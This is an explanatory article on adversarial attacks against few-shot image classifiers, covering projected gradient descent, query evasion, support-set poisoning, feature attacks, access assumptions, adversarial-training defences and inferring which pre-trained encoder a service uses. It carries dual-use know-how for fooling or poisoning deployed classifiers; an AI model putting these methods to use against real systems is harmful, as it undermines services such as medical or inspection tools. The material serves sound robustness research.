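# Black-box attacks on few-shot learning models and the transfer of feature attacks

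## Few-shot classifiers and the two places to attack them

Few-shot learning is machine learning that classifies things from very few labelled examples. An ordinary image classifier learns a fixed list of categories from hundreds or thousands of photographs of each. A few-shot classifier has to sort new photographs into categories that were absent from its training, using perhaps one to twenty labelled photographs of each. This is needed wherever labelled data are scarce. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2022) mentions clinical risk assessment, glaucoma diagnosis and the identification of skin diseases.

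Like other neural networks, few-shot classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which change an image too slightly for a person to notice but cause the classifier to get it wrong. The strongest attacks, called white-box attacks, compute the change from the model's own weights. A black-box attacker can't see the weights of the model they are attacking, called the target. They can compute the change on a model of their own, called the surrogate, and hope it also works on the target, or they can try to learn what they need from the target's outputs. Getting a change made on one model to work on another is the problem of transfer, which remains largely unsolved for few-shot classifiers.

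### Tasks, encoders and heads

A few-shot task has a *support set*, which holds the labelled examples, and a *query set*, which holds the unlabelled images that the classifier must sort. Researchers give the size of a task as N-way K-shot: N classes, with K labelled examples of each. The classifier therefore has NK labelled images to learn from, as Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, spell out. In a 5-way 1-shot task that comes to five images altogether. (The attack literature also uses "query" for a single request to a deployed model. That is a separate thing, and "model call" is a safer name for it.)

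Researchers make many such tasks from an ordinary labelled dataset. For each task, called an *episode*, they draw N classes at random, then K images of each class for the support set, then some of the remaining images from those classes as queries. A common test bed is mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes of 600 small colour photographs each. Researchers use 64 of the classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing, so every test episode consists of classes that are new to the model. A published accuracy is an average over many episodes. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) used 600 in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*.

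Most few-shot classifiers have two parts. The *encoder* is a large network, trained beforehand, that turns an image into a vector of numbers called an embedding. A good encoder gives images of the same kind similar embeddings, even if it wasn't trained on that kind. The *head* is a rule or small classifier, quickly built from the support set, that turns embeddings into labels for the task at hand. Methods differ in how they use the support set and in whether they also use it to change the encoder.

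### Four families of few-shot learner

Metric-based methods classify by distance. In the prototypical network of Snell and colleagues, the head averages the support embeddings of each class into a single vector, the class's *prototype*, and a query image gets the label of the nearest one. With f for the encoder and cₖ for the prototype of class k, the probability of class k for an image x is

p(k | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − cₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖f(x) − cⱼ‖²).

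This formula, a softmax over negative squared distances, has no trainable parameters. Training adjusts only the encoder, raising the probability of the correct class in each episode. Snell and colleagues also point out that expanding the square gives a linear classifier on the encoder's output, with weights 2cₖ and offset −‖cₖ‖², so the encoder has to supply any nonlinearity needed to separate the images.

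For example, suppose the encoder outputs only two numbers per image. Class A has two support examples, with embeddings (1, 0) and (3, 0), so its prototype is their mean, (2, 0). Class B has (0, 2) and (0, 4), so its prototype is (0, 3). A query image has the embedding (1.5, 1). Its squared distance is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25 to A's prototype and 1.5² + 2² = 6.25 to B's. The softmax therefore gives A a probability of exp(−1.25) / (exp(−1.25) + exp(−6.25)), or about 99.3%.

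Gradient-based methods retrain the network for each task. The standard example, MAML (Finn and colleagues), keeps a shared set of weights θ and, when a task arrives, takes one or a few steps of gradient descent on the support examples: θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), where L is the loss on the support set and α is the step size. For each training task, MAML takes the step, measures the loss of the adapted weights θ′ on fresh images of the same classes, and adjusts the starting point θ to reduce that loss, which requires differentiating through the gradient step. A handful of support images can thus alter every layer, so no part of the network is strictly a fixed encoder. R2-D2 and MetaOptNet, which *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein, 2019) examines alongside MAML, compromise by refitting only the last linear layer for each task and leaving the layers below it fixed.

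Amortized methods use a second network to adapt the classifier to each task. One example is conditional neural adaptive processes (CNAPs), from *Fast and Flexible Multi-Task Classification Using Conditional Neural Adaptive Processes* (Requeima, Gordon and colleagues, 2019). An adaptation network takes the whole support set as input and outputs, in a forward pass, the parameters that the classifier needs for the task. These include the weights of the final linear layer and two numbers for each feature map in the encoder. After every convolutional layer, a small module multiplies each feature map by one of its numbers and adds the other. These adjustments amount to fewer than 0.7% of the model's parameters, and the encoder's main weights do not change after pre-training. An attacker who alters a single support image can therefore affect both the final layer and the way the encoder processes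 every other image.

The fourth family only fits a classifier on top of a frozen encoder. In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell all the training classes apart at once, removed its last layer, froze the rest, and fitted a logistic regression to the support embeddings of each test task. On 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet this scored 79.64%, a point above MetaOptNet, the best earlier method in their comparison. With one shot it was slightly behind MetaOptNet (62.02% against 62.64%, within the margin of error) until they added a second round of training in which the network learns from its own outputs. They concluded that a good embedding accounts for most of what the elaborate meta-learning algorithms had achieved.

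Few-shot classifiers are now commonly built on much larger frozen encoders that someone else has trained. The most used is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions; another, DINOv2, was trained on images without labels. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) collected 86 accuracy curves from earlier work on a benchmark of eleven datasets, and all 86 use the same version of CLIP. Their experiments indicate that the choice of encoder affects accuracy more than the choice of head. Their method, a regularised logistic regression that treats each class name as an extra example, scored 71.1% with one image per class on CLIP's features and 87.1% on those of PE-Core-L, a newer and larger encoder. With PE-Core-L features and 16 images per class, it scored 91.4%, while eight older methods scored between 88.6% and 91.0%.

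Prototypes work on such encoders too. *ShellfishNet* (2026), a benchmark of marine molluscs, compares five frozen encoders by building class prototypes on each. DINOv2 does best at every number of shots, with 83.35% at 20. However, all five encoders had already had 100 epochs of supervised training on the dataset, so the comparison tests prototypes as a read-out more than it tests learning of unfamiliar species. The shift to such encoders matters to an attacker mainly because the encoder inside a private classifier may be a file that anyone can download.

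### Adversarial perturbations and projected gradient descent

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an image x that makes the model err on x + δ, although a person would see the same thing in both images. Researchers usually limit the size of the change with the ℓ∞ bound, which lets any number of pixel values change, but none by more than ε. Goldblum and colleagues set ε = 8/255, which is eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale of an ordinary digital image.

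The meaning of ε depends on the pixel scale, and perturbations described as small in two papers can differ greatly in size. Oldewage and colleagues rescale pixels to run from −1 to 1 and state that ε = 0.1 in their experiments permits a change of 10% of the full range. Their ε = 0.3, which they describe as mostly imperceptible, is therefore nearly ten times as large as 8/255.

The attacker wants the image within the box that gives the model the highest loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the reference method for finding it.

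1. Start from the original image plus a random displacement inside the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel value, this tells the attacker whether raising or lowering it increases the loss.
3. Keep only the sign of the gradient, and move every pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Project the result back into the box: any value that has moved more than ε from the original returns to the limit. Implementations also clip values to the valid brightness range.
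5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

One round is x′ = Π(x + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))), where x is the current image, y its true label, θ the model's weights and Π the projection. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2, and its random displacement is zero. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel climbs to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and the projection stops it from going higher. Goldblum and colleagues run 20 rounds with these settings. Four rounds are enough to move a pixel from the centre of the box to its edge, and the rest allow pixels to reverse direction when the gradient changes sign.

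PGD refines the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε. Its use as a benchmark rests on empirical evidence. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much better solutions. Their experiments fall some way short of a proof, since they used two small datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of tiny colour photographs, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. Only step 2 requires the model's weights.

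### Changing a query image, changing the support set

Once an ordinary classifier is in use, an attacker can alter only the image to be classified. A few-shot classifier also learns while in use, from images that may come from outside, which gives the attacker a second input to alter.

In a query attack, the classifier has already learned the task from a clean support set, and the attacker perturbs one query image until the classifier gets it wrong. Security researchers call this evasion. In the toy case above, the boundary between A and B is the line where both squared distances are equal, and the query's embedding (1.5, 1) lies about 0.69 from it. If perturbing the pixels moves the embedding slightly further than that in the right direction, the label changes to B. The prototypes have not moved, so the next image gets its usual label unless the attacker perturbs it too.

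Support poisoning happens earlier. The attacker alters some of the labelled examples that the classifier learns from, which makes it misclassify images the attacker never touched. Oldewage and colleagues describe the aim as influencing "all future test predictions". In the toy case, if the attacker perturbs the second example of class A until its embedding moves from (3, 0) to (8, 0), the prototype of A moves to (4.5, 0). The clean query at (1.5, 1) now has a squared distance of 10 to A and still 6.25 to B, so it gets the label B. A fresh image with the embedding (1, 0) would also get the label B, although one of A's own untouched examples has that same embedding. A real encoder limits how far a small change of pixels can move an embedding. But with K examples per class, shifting one embedding moves the prototype by 1/K of that shift, which is a large fraction because K is small in few-shot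 learning.

Poisoning usually means tampering with a model's training data. In support poisoning, the attacker corrupts only the few examples that define the current task, after the encoder has been trained and deployed. In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) consider this the realistic danger for classifiers built on CLIP, because users often gather those examples from open and untrustworthy sources, and a person inspecting them will not see the perturbation.

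Support poisoning also takes more computation than a query attack. In a query attack, PGD differentiates the loss of a fixed classifier with respect to one image. In support poisoning, the attacker perturbs several support images jointly, and the gradient has to pass back through the learning step. This is easy for a prototypical network, which learns by averaging, and harder for MAML, which takes a gradient step, or CNAPs, which uses an adaptation network. The attacker also does not know the future query images. In the attack by Oldewage and colleagues, he maximises the loss on his own labelled images, a *seed query set*, and relies on the damage extending to other images. It is harder to say how well such a poisoned set works on a model other than the one it was made on.

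A poisoning attack needs a limit on how many images the attacker can change, as well as on how much he can change them. Oldewage and colleagues set both limits, and in some of their experiments the attacker controls 20% of the support images. Lai and colleagues mostly limit only the number, and let the attacker replace those images or their labels with anything he likes. This suits their aim of proving that no attack within the limit can change a prediction. Results under one of these limits are weak evidence about attacks under the other.

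### Reading accuracy against chance

Accuracy under attack is hard to interpret without knowing the accuracy of random guessing, which is 1/N in a balanced task with N classes. For a 5-way task, the standard format for mini-ImageNet, that is 20%. Few-shot accuracies are often not far above this level before an attack, so an attack can reduce a classifier to guessing and still leave an accuracy that suggests the classifier partly works.

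Goldblum and colleagues supply examples at both ends. Against 20-step PGD on the query images, a prototypical network with normal training fell from 70.23% to 0.00% on 5-shot mini-ImageNet, and R2-D2 and MetaOptNet fell to zero as well. Zero is far *below* chance, and it is what a successful query attack should produce, since the attacker knows the right label of each image and pushes that image away from it. (The data matter too. MAML kept 82.28% on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, where on mini-ImageNet it kept 0.03%.)

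They then trained the same kinds of model with attacked query images in every training episode, a defence they call adversarial querying. The hardened prototypical network scored 33.31% on clean 1-shot tasks and 17.69% under attack. A classifier that always answered "class 1" would score 20% on the same test, with or without the attack, so by this standard the hardened network kept no useful accuracy. Reporting the drop as a 47% loss of accuracy would hide this, because it implies that more than half was left. Of the three methods they hardened in this setting, only R2-D2 scored above 20% under attack, at 20.59%. With five shots, R2-D2 scored 31.52% under attack, about 11.5 points above that baseline.

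Chance accuracy means something slightly different for support poisoning, because the later query images are clean. A poisoned classifier that scores 20% in a 5-way task has learned nothing usable from its examples. One that scores well below 20% is making systematic errors, as if it had learned the classes and then swapped their names. Oldewage and colleagues report predictions worse than chance when the attacker has full access to the model. Their main benchmark, Meta-Dataset, draws the number of classes at random for each task, so there is no single chance level to compare an average with. Their preferred measure is the percentage of clean accuracy that the attack removes. It allows comparison between models that start from different accuracies, but it doesn't correct for chance. In a 5-way task, a fall from 40% to 20% counts as a 50% loss, even though it removes all of the classifier's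 advantage over chance.

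## Attacks on the embedding and why they assume full access

A few-shot classifier builds a new head for every task, but most designs keep the same encoder. An attacker who can move an image's embedding far enough may therefore cause a misclassification whichever head is used, even without knowing the classes. Researchers call this a feature attack, though the term has two other uses.

### Three meanings of "feature attack"

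In models that compare embeddings, a feature attack changes an image's pixels to move the encoder's output. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) calls this an embedding-space attack and contrasts it with an output-space attack, which raises the loss of the final classifier.

Researchers who study transfer between ordinary image classifiers use the same term for attacks that disturb a network's inner layers. The attacker still wants the target model to assign a wrong label, but chooses the perturbation by its effect on the surrogate's intermediate activations, hoping that the two networks have more in common in their middle layers than in their final ones.

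In interpretability research, a feature-level attack adds something a person can recognise, such as a patch of animal stripes on an unrelated photograph. The change is usually large and visible, so the ε bound does not apply. Researchers often use these attacks to find out which associations a network has learned. A claim that "feature attacks transfer well" could therefore refer to any of three different experiments. Most feature attacks on few-shot classifiers shift the encoder's output.

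### Untargeted and targeted objectives

An attacker who only wants to damage the embedding can push it as far as possible from where it was. With f for the encoder and D for a measure of distance, the untargeted objective is

max D(f(x + δ), f(x)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

An attacker who wants the image to pass for something in particular picks a destination t in the embedding space and minimises the distance to it:

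min D(f(x + δ), t), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The destination can be the prototype of another class or the embedding of another example. D is usually the squared Euclidean distance or the cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors. Heinrich and colleagues adapt the cosine distance because their encoder turns a recording into a grid of vectors, one for each region of its spectrogram. Their untargeted attack maximises the average distance over the grid, while their targeted attack minimises the distance at the closest position, so only one region has to resemble the target.

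The point of reference can also be a class. *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues) pushes the embeddings of a class's images away from the class mean on three encoders at once. It builds up one shared perturbation per class, a kind of universal perturbation, and uses it during training as the starting point for ordinary attacks.

Because these objectives contain no classifier, they can be used when the task is unknown, but the untargeted one is also inefficient. Heinrich and colleagues compared it with an output-space attack on two birdsong classifiers. One of these compares sounds with prototypes learned from a large training set, so it is not a few-shot model. Their score runs from 1, for a model that keeps all its performance under attack, down towards 0. At ε = 0.001, the untargeted embedding attack left every model at or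 near 1, while the output-space attack reduced the scores to between 0.83 and 0.89. At ε = 0.05, the best-defended prototype model still scored 0.56 against the embedding attack, while no model reached 0.01 against the output-space attack.

### From the embedding back to the pixels

The toy classifier with two-number embeddings shows where the waste comes from, and which parts of an attack depend on the encoder's weights. Class A has its prototype at (2, 0), class B has its prototype at (0, 3), and the query image has the embedding (1.5, 1). For any embedding (f₁, f₂), let the margin m be the squared distance to B's prototype minus the squared distance to A's:

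m = f₁² + (f₂ − 3)² − (f₁ − 2)² − f₂² = 4f₁ − 6f₂ + 5.

The classifier outputs A when the margin m is positive, and here m = 5. The squared embedding terms cancel, so the gradient of m with respect to the embedding is (4, −6) everywhere, which is twice the difference between the two prototypes.

The attacker can't edit the embedding directly, only the pixels. The chain rule links the two:

∇ₓm = J(x)ᵀ ∇_f m,

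where J(x), the Jacobian, lists how strongly each number in the embedding responds to each pixel. Suppose that images have three pixels and the encoder is the linear map f(x) = Wx with W = [[1, 0, 1], [0, 1, 1]]. Then f₁ = x₁ + x₃ and f₂ = x₂ + x₃, and the Jacobian is W itself. The gradient at the pixels is Wᵀ(4, −6) = (4, −6, −2).

Under the ℓ∞ bound, the most damaging change moves every pixel by the full ε against the sign of its slope, so δ = ε(−1, +1, +1). The margin falls by ε(4 + 6 + 2) = 12ε and reaches zero at ε = 5/12, or about 0.417. For x = (1, 0.5, 0.5), which has the right embedding, and ε = 0.42, the attacked image is (0.58, 0.92, 0.92), with embedding (1.5, 1.84), margin −0.04 and label B. One step is exact here because the margin is linear in the pixels. In a deep network the Jacobian changes with the image, so PGD has to recompute it at every step.

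With more than two classes, PGD usually follows the softmax loss. For a prototypical network, the gradient of that loss with respect to the embedding is 2(Σₖ pₖcₖ − c_y), where pₖ is the probability of class k, cₖ is its prototype and c_y is the prototype of the true class. The attack therefore pushes the embedding away from the true prototype and towards the probability-weighted average of all prototypes.

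| Quantity | Value in the example | What the attacker needs to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the query image | (1.5, 1) | W and the image |
| Prototypes | (2, 0) and (0, 3) | W and the support images |
| Slope of the margin in the embedding | (4, −6) | The prototypes |
| Slope of the margin at the pixels | (4, −6, −2) | The prototypes and W |
| Attack step | ε(−1, +1, +1) | The signs of the pixel slopes, and ε |

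W appears twice, in the prototypes and in the Jacobian. An attacker who learned the prototypes but not W would know which way to move the embedding, but not which pixels to change to move it that way. In a real encoder, the Jacobian term comes from a backward pass that uses the weights of every layer.

With the same numbers, we can see why the untargeted objective is weak. Under squared Euclidean distance, the changes that move the embedding furthest are ε(+1, +1, +1) and ε(−1, −1, −1). Each moves it by about 2.83ε, compared with 2ε for the attack on the label. Both score equally on the objective, but the all-positive change lowers the margin by only 4ε, so it needs ε above 1.25 to flip the label, while the all-negative change raises the margin and makes the image look even more like class A. PGD also needs a random displacement at the start, because the unperturbed image is at distance zero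 from itself, which is a minimum, so the gradient there is zero and PGD would never move.

A targeted attack does much better. If the attacker fully minimises the distance to B's prototype, the label flips at an ε just above 0.45, close to the 0.417 needed when attacking the label. The difference comes from the third pixel, which moves the embedding towards B in one coordinate and away from it in the other.

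### Why researchers assume full access

Researchers have four reasons to give the attacker the model's weights, and the reasons differ in how much they justify.

An attack on an ordinary classifier differentiates a network with a fixed last layer, but a few-shot classifier has no last layer until it receives the support set. *Defensive Few-shot Adversarial Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) therefore includes the support set S in the loss, and its one-step attack is x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, S, y)). The paper also assumes that the attacker can manipulate query images but has no access to the support set. Taken literally, this assumption conflicts with the attack, because computing the gradient requires S or something derived from it. The assumption makes sense only if it means that the attacker can't *alter* the support set. The missing last layer is thus a reason to give the attacker access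 to the support set, but it has little bearing on access to the encoder's weights. Once the support set is fixed, so is the classifier. Dong and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the support embeddings of each task and then run AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks, on the resulting classifier.

Support attacks require more of the attacker. Suppose the attacker perturbs the second support image of class A, whose embedding is (3, 0), instead of the query image. The slope of the margin with respect to A's prototype is 2(f − c_A) = (−1, 2). This image contributes half of the prototype, so the slope with respect to its own embedding is (−0.5, 1), and multiplying by Wᵀ gives (−0.5, 1, 0.5) at the pixels. The absolute values add up to 2, compared with 12 for the query image. A small change to the support image therefore has a sixth of the effect on this query, although it also affects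 every later query.

In other families, the step that replaces "half of the prototype" is more complicated. Goldblum and colleagues describe how gradients pass through each kind of adaptation during training. R2-D2 fits its last layer by ridge regression, which has an exact formula. MetaOptNet uses a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates classes with the widest possible margin, and a differentiable solver. Differentiating through MAML involves second derivatives and retracing every gradient step. An attacker can reuse these paths by differentiating with respect to the support pixels instead of the weights. The attacker must then know the learning rule and its settings as well as the encoder, so exact gradients for support poisoning require more knowledge than exact gradients for a query attack.

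Defenders are right in principle to assume that an attacker has full access. Someone with the weights can use any perturbation that an outsider could find within the ε box, so accuracy against the best possible white-box attack is a lower bound on accuracy against attackers with less access. But researchers can only measure accuracy against the attacks they run, which may miss perturbations that would succeed. Dong and colleagues tested R-MAML, a hardened version of MAML, on 1-shot tasks from CIFAR-FS, a benchmark of small photographs, where guessing gives 20% accuracy. With a small four-layer encoder, R-MAML scored 27.61% under 20-step PGD but 15.39% under AutoAttack at the same ε, so PGD alone would have suggested that some robustness remained.

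Another danger is gradient masking, where a model's gradients fail to lead the attack to damaging perturbations that exist. Goldblum and colleagues also ran black-box transfer attacks on their hardened models, because such attacks can expose masking. Even a correct floor doesn't determine how well an outsider would do. If the floor is 0%, an outsider could still succeed every time or never.

The last reason is that researchers usually train the attacked model themselves or download it, so they already have the weights. Heinrich and colleagues justify the white-box setting on the grounds that it allows direct, gradient-based evaluation under controlled budgets. Goldblum and colleagues chose gradient attacks over attacks that estimate gradients from the model's outputs because earlier work had found the former more effective. These are sensible reasons when comparing defences in a laboratory,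 but they don't show what an attacker without the weights can do.

An attack can succeed without full access because it does not need the exact gradient. Computing that gradient at the pixels requires the encoder and, for an attack on the label, the support set or the prototypes as well. In the toy case, ε(−1, +1, +1) flips the label however the attacker found it. A pattern with one wrong sign, ε(−1, +1, −1), still lowers the margin by 8ε and flips the label once ε exceeds 0.625.

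A random guess at the signs has no effect on average, because the effects of the eight sign patterns cancel out. Real images also have far more pixels. A mini-ImageNet photograph of 84 by 84 pixels in three colours has 21,168 values. If all the slopes were equally large, a random pattern of signs would typically have about 1/145 of the effect of the correct one, while a pattern with 60% of the signs right would have a fifth of it. A black-box attacker therefore needs some information about the gradient, but much less than all of it.

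### Adversarial querying and robust few-shot training

White-box attacks are also used to train defences, where assuming full access is harmless because the defender owns the model. Goldblum and colleagues trained few-shot learners against such attacks using *adversarial querying*. Each round of training has four steps.

1. Draw a support set and some query images from a training task.
2. Adapt the model to the clean support set.
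3. Perturb the query images with PGD to maximise the adapted model's loss.
4. Update the starting weights to reduce that loss, differentiating through the adaptation in step 2.

In symbols, with θ for the weights and A(θ, S) for the weights after adaptation to S, training solves

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(F_{A(θ,S)}, x + δ, y) ],

where F is the network and E the average over tasks and query images.

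On CIFAR-FS, as on mini-ImageNet, attacks reduced accuracy to zero for ordinary prototypical networks (from 79.66%), R2-D2 (from 82.81%) and MetaOptNet (from 84.11%). The SVM's wide margin did not protect MetaOptNet. Goldblum and colleagues also adapted a normally trained MAML model to attacked support images at test time, which raised its accuracy under attack on 5-shot mini-ImageNet from 0.03% to 1.55%. The main weakness was evidently in the encoder, and changing the head could not fix it.

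With adversarial querying, R2-D2 scored 57.87% on clean 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks and 31.52% under attack. The same encoder, trained adversarially on all the training classes at once and then given an R2-D2 head, scored 39.13% clean and 25.33% under attack. ADML, an earlier robust variant of MAML, scored 47.75% clean and 18.49% under attack. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, R2-D2 with adversarial querying reached 44.80% under attack. The defence worked, but it lowered R2-D2's clean mini-ImageNet accuracy by more than 15 points from the 73.01% it scored with normal training.

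When Goldblum and colleagues also perturbed the support images during training, MAML's accuracy under attack on 5-shot mini-ImageNet fell from 23.07% to 22.55%. On Omniglot, it fell from 95.85% to 77.73% unless they adapted the model adversarially at test time too. They therefore left support images clean. Their test attacked only query images, so it provides no evidence about resistance to poisoned support sets. In another experiment, they kept the encoder fixed and let MAML adapt only its last layer. This raised accuracy under attack from 23.07% to 25.15% and clean accuracy from 33.45% to 40.06%.

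At about the same time, Li and colleagues proposed a similar defence that also uses white-box attacks inside each training task. They added a penalty on the distance between the features of a clean image and those of its attacked copy, which directly counters feature attacks. The penalty measures that distance relative to the spread of the support set's features, so a shift counts more in directions where the support images hardly differ.

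Later methods outperform adversarial querying by a wide margin. Dong and colleagues reran it and its successors on 2,000 tasks per setting. The table gives their results for 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet with a 12-layer encoder and ε = 8/255. In the last column, adversarial querying scores less than six points above guessing.

| Training method | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial querying | 64.47% | 30.80% | 25.72% |
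| R-MAML | 62.75% | 45.78% | 36.12% |
| Later version of Li and colleagues' method | 64.95% | 50.83% | 46.50% |
| GR (adversarial training on all classes at once) | 64.60% | 50.71% | 47.59% |
| Parameter co-distillation | 68.79% | 53.84% | 50.52% |

The result for GR, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, partly reverses a conclusion of Goldblum and colleagues, who found adversarial training on all classes at once clearly worse than training within tasks. Dong and colleagues argue that the two complement each other. Training within tasks tends to scatter a class over several clusters, some of which overlap with other classes, so a weak attack can push an image into another class. Training on all classes gives cleaner clusters. Dong and colleagues' method trains one encoder each way and repeatedly merges the weights. But with a single example per class, it scores only 33.71%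 under AutoAttack on mini-ImageNet.

### White-box evaluation in 2025

Few-shot researchers have noticed that this may not be the relevant attacker. In *ANROT-HELANet*, Lee, Dam and colleagues (2025) write that robustness to black-box attacks would be desirable in few-shot learning, because the labels of new images are not available in advance. They note that earlier papers, including one by Goldblum and colleagues, used the labels to generate attacks, and they do the same. Their classifier represents each class as a probability distribution and compares distributions by their overlap.

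They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method on 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 50.5% at ε = 0.10 and to 35.6% at ε = 0.30. With adversarial training, accuracy was 78.0% and 66.0% at the same values of ε. Random Gaussian noise lowered the accuracy of the network without adversarial training by at most about five points, as one would expect if the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

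These figures are hard to accept as a measure of robustness. A single gradient step is a weak attack, but 35.6% accuracy at ε = 0.30 is still surprisingly high for an undefended network, since others fall to zero at 8/255, or about 0.03. At ε = 0.05, the reported accuracy exactly equals the clean accuracy, with and without the defence. Lee and colleagues also generate the attacked images in a preliminary step, using a separate attention network and applying the signed step to its feature maps. The gradient may therefore not come from the classifier under test, in which case the attack did not make full use of white-box access.

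Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, used white-box access more thoroughly and found that the weights alone were not enough. The detector they attacked inspects industrial products after seeing one to eight photographs of good ones. A frozen DINOv2 encoder divides each photograph into 1,024 patches and computes an embedding for each, and the detector stores the embeddings from the good examples in a memory bank. For a new photograph, it measures the distance from each patch's embedding to its nearest neighbour in the bank. The anomaly score is the average of the largest 1% of these distances.

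An attacker can differentiate the distance to the nearest neighbour, but the gradient can jump when a small change to the image makes a different stored patch the nearest one. Khan and Krawczyk found these gradients too noisy for PGD, so they used 50 further photographs of good products to train a small network, the DistanceProbe, to predict the distance from a patch's embedding. The rank correlation between its predictions and the true distances exceeded 0.85 in every product category. They then ran PGD with the probe's smooth gradient, backpropagated through DINOv2 to the pixels, to raise the scores of normal patches and lower those of defective ones.

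AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a defective product a higher score than a good one, so guessing gives 50%. With four examples and ε = 8/255, the attack cut AUROC from 97.5% to 25.8% on the benchmark MVTec-AD, from 91.2% to 24.9% on VisA and from 78.7% to 32.1% on MPDD. After the attack, the detector mostly ranked good products as more suspicious than defective ones.

The probe is a surrogate for the head only. Every gradient still passed through the target's own encoder, so the experiment shows that an attacker can replace an awkward head with an approximation, but not whether the encoder could be replaced too. Khan and Krawczyk also note that AutoAttack does not directly apply to such a detector, because the attack requires a trained classification layer.

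They then defended the detector by scoring several slightly shifted copies of the image and taking the median distance for each patch, and by training a small network to clean up the embeddings. This raised the AUROC under attack on MVTec-AD back to 76.2%, but an attack adapted to the defence lowered it to 67.1%. On VisA, the adapted attack did slightly less damage than the plain one despite using knowledge of the defence, leaving the AUROC at 62.5% compared with 61.8%.

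Some of this attacker's resources are more realistic than others. DINOv2 is public, but the attacker in this experiment also had the memory bank, 50 extra photographs from the same production line and a map showing which pixels of each test image were defective.

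## What an attacker without the weights can know, see and change

Khan and Krawczyk's attacker had access to both the public encoder, DINOv2, and the private memory bank. Without the memory bank, the attack would fall between white-box and black-box, because the attacker could still compute exact gradients through DINOv2. The two terms suit an ordinary classifier, which is a single trained network that the attacker either has or lacks. A few-shot classifier has more parts, and an attacker may know only some of them.

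NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system, but may be able to submit inputs and receive predictions. Attackers in between are "gray-box". For example, they might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data. Many realistic attackers of few-shot classifiers are gray-box, but the category is too broad for us to predict what any of them can do.

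Few-shot researchers also use the terms inconsistently. In *Robust Few-Shot Ensemble Learning with Focal Diversity-Based Pruning* (2024), a black-box attacker does not know the model and computes the perturbation on another few-shot learner. Lee and colleagues connect "black-box" with missing labels. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) calls an attacker "grey-box" if they know the pre-trained encoder and some details of how its user tuned it. In *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (2021), white-box access means the weights, the architecture and the support set, so an attacker without the support set would not have white-box access.

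Research outside few-shot learning had already used "black-box" for attackers with different levels of knowledge. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) point to two papers with "black-box" attackers, one who knew all the features the classifier used and one who had only the raw data. They proposed describing an attacker by four things: the features they know, the learning algorithm they know, the training examples they have, and the features they can modify. When they restricted the attacker on all four, an existing evasion attack worked less well than under the usual black-box assumptions.

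### The parts that can be hidden

A service can keep its encoder's weights, architecture and training data secret. An attacker who knows the architecture or has the training data can train a closer surrogate, but needs the weights to compute exact gradients. If the encoder's weights are public, an attacker who learns which encoder the service uses can download them.

Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, showed how to identify the encoder a service uses. They took ten ordinary photographs and a list of candidate encoders. For each candidate and photograph, they adjusted five images of random noise until the candidate gave them nearly the same embedding as the photograph. Such an image should match the photograph only under that encoder. They then sent the adjusted images to the service and counted, for each candidate, how often the service gave an image the same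 label as its photograph. If one candidate's count was far above the others, they inferred that the service used that encoder.

One attack identified the encoder behind 16 of 18 image classifiers from their labels alone, and named no encoder for the other two. The classifiers were built from six encoders and three datasets. Preparing the images took a million calls to each candidate encoder, at an estimated cost of $100. The service itself had to answer only 310 calls, for ten photographs and 300 adjusted images (50 for each of the six candidates).

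The test is less reliable than its score of 16 out of 18 suggests. When Fu and colleagues removed the correct encoder from the list, the test picked a wrong one in one of six cases, although they claim in their introduction that it never makes false-positive predictions. In one success, only one of the 50 adjusted images got the matching label, which was enough because the other candidates had no matches. They also trained their classifiers on full datasets of ten or 101 classes. A 5-way few-shot classifier has only five labels, so accidental matches would be more common.

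The attacker may also not know the adaptation rule, which turns the support set into a classifier. In describing the strongest attacker on a few-shot classifier, *FCert* (2024) lists the algorithm and its hyperparameters separately from the encoder's parameters and the clean support images. For a query attack on a frozen encoder, the attacker may be able to approximate the head, as Khan and Krawczyk did with their probe. The rule matters more in MAML or CNAPs because they also adapt the encoder, so an attacker with only the pre-trained weights does not have the network that will process the query image.

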